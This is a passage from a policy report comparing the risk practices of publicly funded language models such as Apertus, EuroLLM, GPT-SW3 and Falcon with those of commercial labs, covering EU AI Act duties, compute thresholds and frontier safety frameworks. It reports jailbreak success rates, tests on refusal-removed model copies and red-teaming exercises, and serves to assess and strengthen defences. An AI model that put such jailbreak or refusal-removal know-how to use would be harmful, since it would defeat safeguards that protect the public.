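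A deployer can still fix some problems itself. The auditors recommend checking that a question is on topic before the model sees it, and having the system decline to answer when its search finds only weak evidence. No model developer could do this for UNICC, because only UNICC knows which topics its service should ignore, such as sitcoms. The auditors also advise repeating the tests after every change to the model or software. That is sound advice but demanding to follow, since this audit used more than 2,000 prompts, several AI judges, human checkers and money from the canton of Geneva. Jaggi's laboratory and UNICC have offered the method to other public bodies (EPFL, 2026), which should cut the cost of the next audit. The tests were mostly in English and covered single questions, so a multilingual service would still need to add its own languages and longer conversations.

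### Singapore's tests and other outside checks

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four models: SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Cohere's Aya. The testers wrote prompts in English and their own languages. They included specialists in language and culture, who can recognise an insult that an English-trained classifier would miss. Giving a public model the same test as commercial ones is also a good way to find out whether local development makes a difference.

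The exercise tested for bias in the 2024 versions of SEA-LION, so its results are little help in judging whether the model would assist a criminal. AI Singapore has since built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus, which divides responsibility among more organisations. The Swiss team trained the original refusals, AI Singapore changed the weights, and a company in Jakarta might add the filters and run the service. If that service gives dangerous medical advice in Indonesian, each of the three can plausibly blame another. AI Singapore is best placed to test the adapted model because it knows what it changed and has the language skills.

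Some outside checks assess a model's documentation more than its behaviour. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* grades the public summary of the model's training data at C and C+, and gives the summary's description of scraped web pages close to zero on most measures. These grades are surprising for a fully open model, although much of the missing information is in the team's scripts. A better summary would help deployers who can't read code, but it wouldn't show whether the model is safe.

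Open weights make it easy for outsiders to start testing a model, but they don't give anyone a reason to fund the tests. Government safety institutes concentrate on the most capable commercial models because those are the most likely to cause severe harm. A modest fund for testing national models in their main languages would fill much of this gap.

### Did version 1.5 fix what users reported?

At the first release, the Apertus team opened a public GitHub repository where users can report bad answers. Public reporting suits factual errors and insults, since anyone can see the report and add another example, but it is less suited to working jailbreaks because others can learn the attack from the report. Software projects often take reports of such flaws at a private address and publish the details after a fix.

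Jaggi told EPFL that version 1.5 "incorporates feedback from the first release". EPFL's notice lists improvements in reasoning and instruction following but doesn't link them to individual reports. Kruckenberg's experience at Liip suggests that at least some common complaints led to changes. He told Swissinfo that 1.5 gives more useful answers and is more willing to decline when it lacks information. But it still trailed commercial models on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. UNICC's auditors had found the same two weaknesses in their system. They published their results less than three weeks before version 1.5 came out, probably too late to affect it, although Jaggi could have known of them earlier.

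Anyone can check whether reported problems were fixed, because both versions are still available. Winkler found that the first 70B model miscounted the letters in "strawberry", repeated itself endlessly in Ladin, a small language of the Italian Alps, and failed to understand a simple question in Romansh. A tester could try his questions and the problems reported on GitHub on both versions and publish the results in a table. The developers could do this before each release to show users that reporting problems is worthwhile.

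A fix also has to reach the people who need it. The 70 deployers don't get version 1.5 automatically, and some will have good reasons to wait, such as having to repeat tests. The team can tell its newsletter subscribers about a new release. For a serious fault, a separate security notice would be better. It would name the affected versions, including the 16 compact models the team released in June 2026 and any adapted models it knows of.

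Since September 2026 the team has had a new source of feedback, because Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, offers Apertus 1.5 in its assistant Lumo. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), Imanol Schlag called feedback from real use the one thing that open models had lacked. Blick reports that users who explicitly agree share their chats with the researchers in anonymised form, while other chats remain private.

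Volunteered chats should help make Apertus more useful, but they will reveal little about misuse. A fraudster won't volunteer his chats, and someone in a mental health crisis may not want to either. The researchers could partly make up for this by paying testers to pose as such users in Lumo. They also need to be careful with the chats they receive, because removing a user's name doesn't make a chat anonymous if she has described her illness and employer.

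### Why incidents are hard to see

The faults that deployers describe publicly are mostly ordinary errors, but even these can be hard to trace. When Liip's tool gave an inaccurate population figure for Zurich, the error came partly from the model and partly from the search system, which hadn't selected the latest source. A resident would have seen only the wrong number and complained to Liip or the city, so the Apertus team might never have heard about it.

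Deliberate misuse is harder still to detect, because the developers of Apertus and GPT-SW3 can't see what people do with the models on their own computers. OpenAI can search ChatGPT accounts for fraud and propaganda, and it publishes reports on some of the users it bans. If more incidents were recorded for ChatGPT than for a national model, the difference would therefore mainly reflect how many people use each and whether anyone can monitor that use.

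Hosting companies could see more than the developers do, and they could share totals of blocked requests and confirmed cases of abuse without handing over anyone's chats. The Netherlands already has a public register of algorithms used by its government. Public bodies elsewhere could keep a similar register that lists the exact model version behind each service, its guardrails and a contact for complaints. A journalist who found a dangerous answer in one canton's chatbot could then warn every other office that uses the same model.

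## What rules and promises on severe risks apply to public developers?

No law yet requires the developers of the main public models to test for severe risks, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. The EU AI Act includes such a requirement, but it is presumed to apply only to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Training the larger Apertus 1.5 model has used 70–80% of that amount. Among the four main projects, only Falcon's developer, TII, has itself promised to publish a plan for severe risks, and it apparently hadn't done so by December 2025.

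### The EU's two levels of duties

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, offering the weights for download on a public website counts as putting the model on the market, so the Swiss and Emirati developers have to comply too. If a consortium built the model, as with EuroLLM, the coordinator is usually the responsible provider under the guidelines.

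Article 53 of the Act sets four duties for all providers. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires a developer to assess whether its model would help someone make a weapon.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute. It can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate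 a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable or widely used.

### Exemptions for open models and for research

Open-source developers don't have to provide the two kinds of documentation, and those outside the EU don't need an authorised representative there. All open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

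The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5 leaves the EU representative field blank. The institute probably doesn't need a representative under the open-source exemption, but it would have to appoint one if a later version had systemic risk.

A model that anyone can download doesn't automatically count as open source under the Act. The Commission's guidelines allow a licence to include proportionate safety restrictions, but not to require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The acceptable use policy for Apertus is therefore probably compatible with the exemption. Falcon 180B probably doesn't qualify because hosting companies need a separate licence, a requirement TII dropped for later models.

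The Act's research exemption covers only models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university's models aren't automatically exempt. Apertus and EuroLLM are open to commercial users, and the Swiss institute's form lists 14 July 2026 as the date for placing Apertus 1.5 on the EU market. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If the Act had applied in 2023, AI Sweden's restricted release of GPT-SW3 would have been a borderline case, because companies and public bodies were trying the model on real work.

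### Dates and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then, such as Falcon 180B and the first EuroLLM-9B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The first Apertus came out one month after the duties began and EuroLLM-22B four months after, so neither had a transition period.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the release of Apertus 1.5. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of €15 million would be more than two-thirds of the ETH Board's four-year grant to the Swiss AI Initiative. A withdrawal order would achieve less, because it wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

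Enforcement may well begin with mistakes in the paperwork. For example, the Swiss institute claims on its form that the Goldfish training method "disables verbatim memorization" of passages longer than 50 tokens. In its own tests, the Apertus team found 22 cases in which the first version closely reproduced much longer passages. The claim is wrong, but it concerns copyright, and the form has no section on weapons or cyberattacks.

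### How close are the models to the threshold?

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute $C$ of a language model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

To predict one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which brings the total to $6N$ per token. For the first Apertus-70B, this gives

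$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 6.3\times10^{24}.$$

The table applies the same rule to the largest model of each main project.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 40B | 40B | 0.372T | $8.9\times10^{22}$ | 0.9% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6B | 4.1T | $5.6\times10^{23}$ | 5.6% |
| Falcon 180B | 180B | 3.5T | $3.8\times10^{24}$ | 38% |
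| Apertus-70B, first version | 70B | 15T | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | 63% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70B | 17T | $7.1\times10^{24}$ | 71% |

GPT-SW3 may not count as a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines use $10^{23}$ FLOP as a rough minimum for a model that generates text, and the largest GPT-SW3 model falls just short of it. AI Sweden may therefore have no duties for GPT-SW3 as a general-purpose model, even after August 2027.

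The rule of thumb slightly underestimates the number of operations because it leaves out those that relate each token to earlier ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted in more detail and got $6.74\times10^{24}$ operations for the first Apertus-70B, 7% more than the rule of thumb gives.

The training speeds that EPFL and its partners published for version 1.5 allow a similar check. In the first stage of the added training, each processor performed 325 trillion operations per second and handled 713 tokens per second, or about $4.6\times10^{11}$ operations per token. The other two main stages took about the same number of operations per token. The last four stages, which taught the model to handle long documents, took up to three times as many per token. The added training used about $1.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP, bringing the total to about $7.9\times10^{24}$, or 79% of the threshold. This excludes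 post-training, which also counts towards the legal total.

Apertus 1.5 therefore remains below the threshold, but its successor may cross it. The same 70B model would cross it if the developers trained it on another 5 to 7 trillion tokens. A new model with 100 billion parameters would cross it after about 17 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus 1.5 has already been trained on. Swissinfo reports that Apertus 2.0 is on the official roadmap for 2027. The team will have to decide its size and training data well before then, and that decision could determine whether Article 55 applies.

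EUROPA, the planned EU-backed model with more than 400 billion parameters, will probably cross the threshold. If it uses all its parameters for each token, it would cross after training on 4.2 trillion tokens, about as many as EuroLLM-22B was trained on. If it uses only some of them for each token, as many large models do, it could train on more tokens before crossing. With 40 billion active parameters, for example, it would cross at 42 trillion tokens.

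Public funders can do this calculation before training begins, since an application for supercomputer time must include the size of the planned run. EuroHPC or the Swiss supercomputing centre could ask any project that expects to pass half the threshold to prepare a plan for severe risks, and release the last part of the computing time only once the plan is ready. Private investors could also demand a plan, but a public computing centre is better placed to do so because it can stop the run.

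### What Swiss and UAE law add

Swiss law adds very little on severe risks. Switzerland has no general AI law, although its data protection law applies when an AI system processes personal data. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also decided to prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026. If the draft follows the convention closely, it will deal mainly with discrimination and transparency, and the EU's rules will remain the main legal constraint on future versions of Apertus.

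The UAE doesn't have a general AI law either. In 2024 its government published a nonbinding charter of 12 principles for AI, including safety and human oversight. The federal data protection law exempts government bodies that handle personal data, which may well include TII. Abu Dhabi can order TII to test a Falcon model for severe risks at any time, but a written rule would let outsiders check whether TII had done it.

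### Does low capability justify light testing?

The best argument for testing public models lightly is that they are far less capable than the leading commercial ones. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, the larger Apertus 1.5 model solved 10% with its thinking mode switched off. OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and newer commercial models have overtaken GPT-5. The comparison favors GPT-5 a little because it reasoned before answering. But thinking mode raised the smaller Apertus model's mathematics scores by at most 20 points, and a similar gain for the larger model would close less than a quarter of the gap.

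Apertus is also poorly suited to working alone on long tasks, an ability that matters for major cyberattacks and loss of control. EPFL and its partners did not design its post-training for such work, and Apertus can't use its thinking mode and outside tools together. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, the security company that had early access, judged it significantly less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models. The company also found that Apertus didn't follow required output formats reliably enough for anyone to automate an attack.

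EuroLLM seems even further from automating such tasks. The Swiss team tested how well models call outside software, which requires choosing the right function and filling in its inputs. EuroLLM-9B scored 31.1%, compared with 70.1% for the larger Apertus 1.5 model and 71.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The older Falcon and GPT-SW3 models date from 2023, so criminals looking for a capable model have had better options for years.

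The argument is weaker for knowledge about weapons. On WMDP, the multiple-choice test of such knowledge, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored about 57%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B scored 46%, although it handles long documents far better than Apertus. So developers can't infer from a poor mathematics score that a model contains little information about dangerous biology. Large models probably store more facts, even if they are worse at using them.

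The Apertus team's manual tests assumed an attacker at home, without the equipment to produce biological weapons. But a worker in a university laboratory may have the equipment and need only the knowledge. This case is more worrying for a model that can explain science in many languages. Spiez Laboratory, one of the Swiss government bodies with early access, would be well placed to test for it.

Safety training doesn't make up for these gaps. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of plain HarmBench requests but 31.5% of those with jailbreaks. EPFL and its partners conclude that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited capability. This protection weakens whenever the developers make a more capable model, and EPFL says the team plans regular releases with "steadily expanding capabilities".

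How capable public models are matters more than how far they lag behind commercial ones. If they remain two years behind, public models in 2028 will be able to do what the best commercial models can do in 2026, and anyone will be able to download them and remove their refusals. Having better commercial models by then won't make the public ones less useful to an attacker, but better defences might, for example if companies use newer models to find and fix their security flaws first.

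Light testing for severe risks is therefore reasonable for today's public models, as long as someone checks whether this is still true for each new version. For a small model that scores well below existing open ones, a few days of expert testing on a copy that doesn't refuse requests would probably be enough. A model trained with close to $10^{25}$ FLOP needs much more testing, even if it is slightly below the legal threshold. The threshold is only a rough measure of capability. Qwen3.5 9B would need 185 trillion training tokens to reach it, yet it is better than the larger Apertus model at some tasks.

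Public developers should still test thoroughly for ordinary harms. Bad medical advice in Serbian can hurt someone even if the model that gave it couldn't help a terrorist.

### Who signed the Code of Practice?

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties in Article 53, and a third on safety and security covers those in Article 55. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code is temporary, until Europe has agreed technical standards. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews when the duties began that there were about 26 first signatories, and that companies have to follow the Act whether or not they sign.

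By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. None of the main developers of Apertus, EuroLLM, GPT-SW3 or Falcon was on it. Several companies with ties to public models were:

- Domyn, which leads EUROPA, signed all three chapters.
- Aleph Alpha, a partner in OpenEuroLLM, did the same.
- LINAGORA, a French software company, had trained its Lucie model on a French public supercomputer.
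- Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, belongs to Swisscom, the strategic partner of Apertus.

Domyn's signature matters most because the safety chapter would apply to the EUROPA model if the model passed the threshold. But a leader's signature doesn't automatically bind its consortium. The Commission is funding EUROPA, so it could make the safety chapter a condition of the grant for all partners.

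In Switzerland, EPFL and its partners publish a document called a Code of Practice for Apertus, but EPFL states in its form that it hasn't signed the Commission's code. The Apertus document covers transparency and copyright, not safety and security. The team publishes it voluntarily and doesn't claim that it fulfils any legal duty. A town that chooses Apertus because it has a "Code of Practice" might wrongly assume that the developers have accepted the European rules on severe risks.

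A public developer's failure to sign the code is only weak evidence that it neglects severe risks. The safety chapter doesn't apply to models below the threshold, and open-source developers are already exempt from much of the paperwork that the code is meant to simplify. EuroLLM's members would therefore gain little legal certainty by signing. The Apertus team has more reason to sign, because it may soon need the safety chapter and would benefit from trying it out on a model where mistakes matter less.

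### What TII and G42 promised in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including TII and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If it couldn't, it would have to refrain from developing or releasing the model. Each company also promised to have people inside and outside the company test its models for severe risks, and to explain publicly how it was keeping the commitments.

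METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the results. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that four more companies joined later and that twelve had published policies. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed G42 among those twelve and TII among six signatories without a framework, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. It is unclear whether TII has published a framework since then, but if it has not, it is now about 20 months late.

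TII can argue that it has nothing to assess, because "frontier AI" is defined to cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and no Falcon model comes close to that in 2026. That is a good reason not to run expensive tests on a 7B model, but TII should still have published something, because it signed as a company that expected the commitments to matter for its work. It could have met the deadline with a few pages explaining why Falcon was below the frontier and what would change that.

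TII's failure to publish a framework by that date is harder to excuse because G42 had published one. Both are in Abu Dhabi and have close ties to its rulers, so state influence and local law can't explain the difference. G42 has more contact with American companies, including its investor Microsoft, and may have felt more pressure to reassure them. METR doesn't endorse the policies it lists, so being listed shows only that a company has published a policy.

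The South Korean company Naver also signed in Seoul and has published a framework. Its subsidiary Naver Labs is a member of the EuroLLM consortium. The framework doesn't bind the consortium's other seven members, but Naver's staff could help them write their own.

### A framework for developers below the frontier

METR has also written a sample policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. METR describes it as an illustration, not a recommendation. Even so, it is a better starting point for public developers than the largest companies' long frameworks, which are written for developers with the budget for months of testing.

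For Apertus, such a framework could fit on two pages. The team would estimate the training compute before each run and publish the figure. After training, it would remove the refusals from a copy of the model and compare that copy with the best available open-weight models on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, in the main languages. If an existing model was clearly more useful to an attacker in every comparison, the team could continue with light tests. Otherwise, it would delay the release and bring in outside experts.

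The Apertus team already does some of this. It tests copies of its models that don't refuse requests and gives specialists early access, and a single likely and serious risk can block a release. A written framework would define in advance what counts as serious, so the team couldn't relax its standard as a launch approached. That would be useful for version 2.0 because, according to the Swiss institute's form, the team has already begun to emphasise medical and scientific data. The larger model's WMDP score also rose by about two points between versions 1.0 and 1.5. That increase is not alarming, but without a limit agreed beforehand, the team could say the same about every later increase.

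## Did public funding produce different risk practices from commercial labs?

Public funding probably had little direct effect on how the developers of the four main models handle risk. These developers mostly disclose more about their training data than companies do, and they test much less for severe risks than the leading American labs. But TII discloses far less about Falcon than the Swiss team does about Apertus, and companies differ just as widely. The size of a model, the decision to publish its weights and the laws that apply to its developer explain more about the developer's risk practices than the source of funding does.

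### Commercial practice in 2026

In a frontier safety framework, a company promises that if a model passes a set level of a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will add safeguards or stop. METR had found twelve such frameworks by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

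Companies publish test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises several. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists seek the model's help with known weapons. It also tested versions without the usual refusal training, which serve the same purpose as the Apertus team's abliterated copies. OpenAI questioned GPT-5.5 about problems in 52 laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 people with PhDs. The Apertus team compared its models with other open models and with information available online, so its tests don't show how the models compare with a trained biologist.

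Outside groups also test the leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute had Opus 4.7 attack a simulated company network, and its American counterpart was one of the groups that tested GPT-5.5.

A company that keeps its weights private can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic gave the public only a successor with extra safeguards, Fable 5. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. The Swiss government couldn't suspend Apertus in this way, because anyone may already have a copy.

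Promises to pause training are much weaker. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of pausing frontier development, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

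### How good is it?

The institute's seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The three companies best known for open weights scored much lower, with Meta at 1.32, Alibaba at 0.87 and Mistral last at 0.33.

The reviewers also had serious complaints about the leading companies. Almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI's leadership can also overrule the group that advises it on safety. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect incidents or pauses later that summer.

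*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed study, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If $s_{ik}$ is company $i$'s score on criterion $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, this score is

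$$\text{peer ceiling} = \sum_{k=1}^{65} w_k \max_i s_{ik}.$$

The result is 54%, three times the median, so a typical company could triple its score without inventing anything, but it would still miss almost half of what the criteria require. The gap is widest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and all twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept.

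Companies also revise these promises often. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. Stelling and colleagues point out that if a company doesn't explain a revision, outsiders can't easily tell whether it corrects a mistake or weakens a promise.

Both assessments have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. They wrote the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that also gave the Future of Life Institute its indicators and evidence on frameworks, so the two assessments don't independently confirm each other on that subject. The institute's index also gives credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, though a company could refuse both and still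 test its models well.

Neither assessment includes the developers of Apertus, EuroLLM, GPT-SW3 or Falcon. These developers would probably get very low marks, because the criteria are designed for developers that have a framework. The low marks would partly reflect a difference in purpose, since a developer of a small translation model has less reason to write a framework.

### The public models beside three other groups

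Developers of open models are sometimes a fairer comparison for a public model than OpenAI is, so the table separates closed frontier labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, which have all released open weights. It also includes OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 releases every intermediate checkpoint as well as the final models.

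The index graded Meta on Muse Spark, which is not an open-weight model, so the results provide little evidence about the tests Meta runs before publishing weights.

| Practice | Apertus | EuroLLM | GPT-SW3 | Falcon | Closed frontier labs | Meta, Mistral, Alibaba | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | Sources, and scripts to rebuild the data | Web text and instruction examples | Description of the mixture | Description of filtering for older models | General descriptions | Often little beyond the amount of text | Data, code and checkpoints |
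| Opt-outs | Applied to crawls back to 2013 | None described | None described | None described | Sites can block the companies' crawlers | Varies | Unclear |
| Harmful-output tests | Broad, in several languages | None in the developers' report | None in the developers' paper | Toxicity of older training text | Broad | Better results for Alibaba than Mistral | Outsiders can test each training stage |
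| Severe-risk tests | Limited manual tests and WMDP | None in the developers' report | None in the developers' paper | No framework by December 2025 | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, AI research | Meta tested Muse Spark; none reported for Alibaba's and Mistral's flagships | No framework by December 2025 |
| Outside testing | Three expert organisations before release of 1.5 | By the Swiss team, on earlier versions | Approved users, not hired attackers | Possible on downloaded models | Before release, but seldom independent | Some for Meta, little for the others | Possible on all checkpoints |
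| Release control | Open to all, after brief expert access for 1.5 | Open to all | Approved users for ten months, then all | Mostly open, with changing licences | Company can limit or withdraw access | None once weights are public | Open to all |
| Monitoring | Only chats that Lumo users volunteer | None on downloaded copies | None on downloaded copies | Possible on TII's own platform | Company can search accounts for abuse | Only on the companies' own services | None on downloaded copies |
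| Incident reporting | Public page for bad answers | No procedure described | Community forums | No procedure described | Some reports on misuse | Patchy | Public code repository |

The table shows only what developers have published, and a company may run tests it doesn't publish. Even so, the four public projects have no common approach to safety. The Swiss team is strong on data and increasingly careful about testing, AI Sweden controlled its release, and the EuroLLM team published a great deal, but no safety tests.

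### Apertus and Falcon: the same kind of funder

Public funding alone doesn't make a developer open. Governments paid for both Apertus and Falcon, but the Swiss team behind Apertus published its sources, data scripts, alignment principles and unflattering safety results, while TII offers a much less complete account of Falcon. Being based in Abu Dhabi doesn't prevent openness, since another of the emirate's institutes has released large models with their data and code.

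The developers' employers and aims are a better explanation. University researchers build their careers on publications, and the Swiss AI Initiative announced that the Apertus report had been accepted at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. TII's researchers publish too, but the institute's parent council also owns a business that sells Falcon-based products. Keeping part of the recipe secret may help that business.

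The funder's conditions also matter, and they seem to matter more than whether the funder is a government. The ETH Board expected open models, and the project it funded produced one. Abu Dhabi's main published reasons for removing Falcon's royalties were to widen the model's use and to take a leading position in AI, and TII could do both without disclosing all its data. Two projects are too few to measure this effect, but they show that public funding alone doesn't ensure disclosure.

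### Apertus and OLMo: similar openness, different money

Ai2's OLMo is fully open, although it isn't mainly a public project. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes language models, and it includes OLMo and Apertus because their training data is known and their developers released checkpoints after each stage of post-training. Ai2 didn't appear on METR's December 2025 list of developers with frontier safety policies either. In these respects, Apertus is more like OLMo, a privately founded American project, than like Falcon.

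Openness helps researchers find out where a model's safety comes from. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7B OLMo 3 model on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. After training on example answers, the version for ordinary conversation did so for 3.0%. Preference training with DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.9%.

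DPO had almost the opposite effect on Apertus 1.5, which began to refuse far more often. The tests differ, but the same method can evidently make a model more permissive or more cautious, depending on the examples and the rest of the training, and funders rarely have any say in those choices.

Outsiders can also change OLMo's safety training because Ai2 publishes the instruction examples along with the weights. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) removed a set of safety data and every reply that began with a refusal from these examples, and added its own safety examples.

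Apertus differs most clearly from the other project in its strict opt-out policy and its charter, which its developers present as Swiss. But both the policy and the charter rely partly on American companies. To align the smaller Apertus 1.5 model with the charter, EPFL and its partners had a judge model read each answer alongside the charter and suggest improvements. They tried prompts from Ai2's preference data but got the best results with prompts from an English-language safety dataset made by Gretel, an American company.

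The contrast in funding is also only partial. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014, and that his company and later his estate paid for it. Its main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation set up on his instructions. But the head of OLMo also led a $152 million project with Nvidia and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, so OLMo's developers have had some public money. The comparison still shows that a developer can publish everything without relying mainly on the state, and that a mostly private non-profit can have the same gap in severe-risk planning as a public project.

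### How much does scale explain?

Scale explains much of the difference in severe-risk testing. Anthropic has good reason to test a model that finds thousands of security flaws, while Apertus can't reliably follow the output formats needed to automate an attack. None of the four main public models has exceeded the EU's compute threshold. AI Sweden had less reason than Anthropic to spend money testing whether its model, GPT-SW3, could help someone make biological weapons.

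But scale doesn't explain the companies' behaviour nearly as well. The Future of Life Institute found no reported tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks for Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, both flagship models from companies whose systems are far more capable than Apertus. Meanwhile, Naver and Cohere have published frameworks, although neither was among the nine companies the institute considered important enough to grade.

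The institute's grades also show that privately funded companies differ widely in their safety efforts. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's. It therefore makes little sense to compare public developers with companies in general. Public developers do less than Anthropic on severe risks, but the Apertus team has published more about tests for such risks than the institute found for Mistral's flagship model.

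### Openness and law

Publishing a model's weights rules out some safety practices. Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards reached its "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". If Meta had published the weights, users could have trained the model not to refuse and run it without filters, so the lower rating would have been hard to defend. A public team with the same test result would have to withhold the weights, against the wishes of most of its funders, or accept the higher risk.

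The law seems to influence which risks public developers work on. In mid-2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's website described Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" and listed opt-outs, removal of personal details and protection against memorisation. These measures correspond fairly well to the Act's ordinary copyright duties and to European data protection rules. No comparable law required testing for weapons knowledge, and the first version of Apertus had much less thorough tests for it than work on data.

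By October, the website of EPFL and its partners listed the same three measures under "Responsible at Scale" and no longer mentioned the Act in that passage. The developers may have wanted to avoid a legal claim after enforcement began in August, so the change doesn't show that they care less about the law. Either way, they took these measures before anyone could fine them for not doing so.

Law can't be the whole explanation because EuroLLM's developers work under the same Act and described no comparable removal of opted-out pages. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before the EU or California required one. Companies also face different rules. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to submit their frameworks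 to the AI Office, so a European company might have a framework that isn't public. China had no binding national rules on frontier risks when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, which may partly explain Alibaba's low score.

Funding, scale, openness and law also depend on each other. Small public budgets keep the models small, public funders prefer open weights, and small models stay below the threshold for stricter EU duties. Separating these causes properly would require a large, closed public model or a large sample of projects. The present evidence suggests that scale accounts for much of the gap in severe-risk testing, openness for most of the gap in control after release, and law and university norms for much of the care Swiss developers took with data.

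### A direct comparison of national and commercial models

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares models built for particular countries with global commercial ones, testing cultural knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks. It defines a model as "sovereign" if it comes mainly from a domestic company or institution, uses local data and offers a national alternative to the dominant models. This group is much broader than publicly funded models and includes Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen. The only model in the study from a mainly publicly backed developer is AI Sweden's Nordic-Llama3-8B, a later model than GPT-SW3.

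The safety test wrapped ten harmful requests in 75 jailbreak prompts, for 750 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded in 15.6% of attempts against Meta's Llama3-8B and in 32.2% to 73.6% of attempts against models from smaller companies with a mainly domestic market. Nordic-Llama3-8B, which AI Sweden made by training Llama3-8B further on Nordic text, was roughly two to three times as vulnerable as the original.

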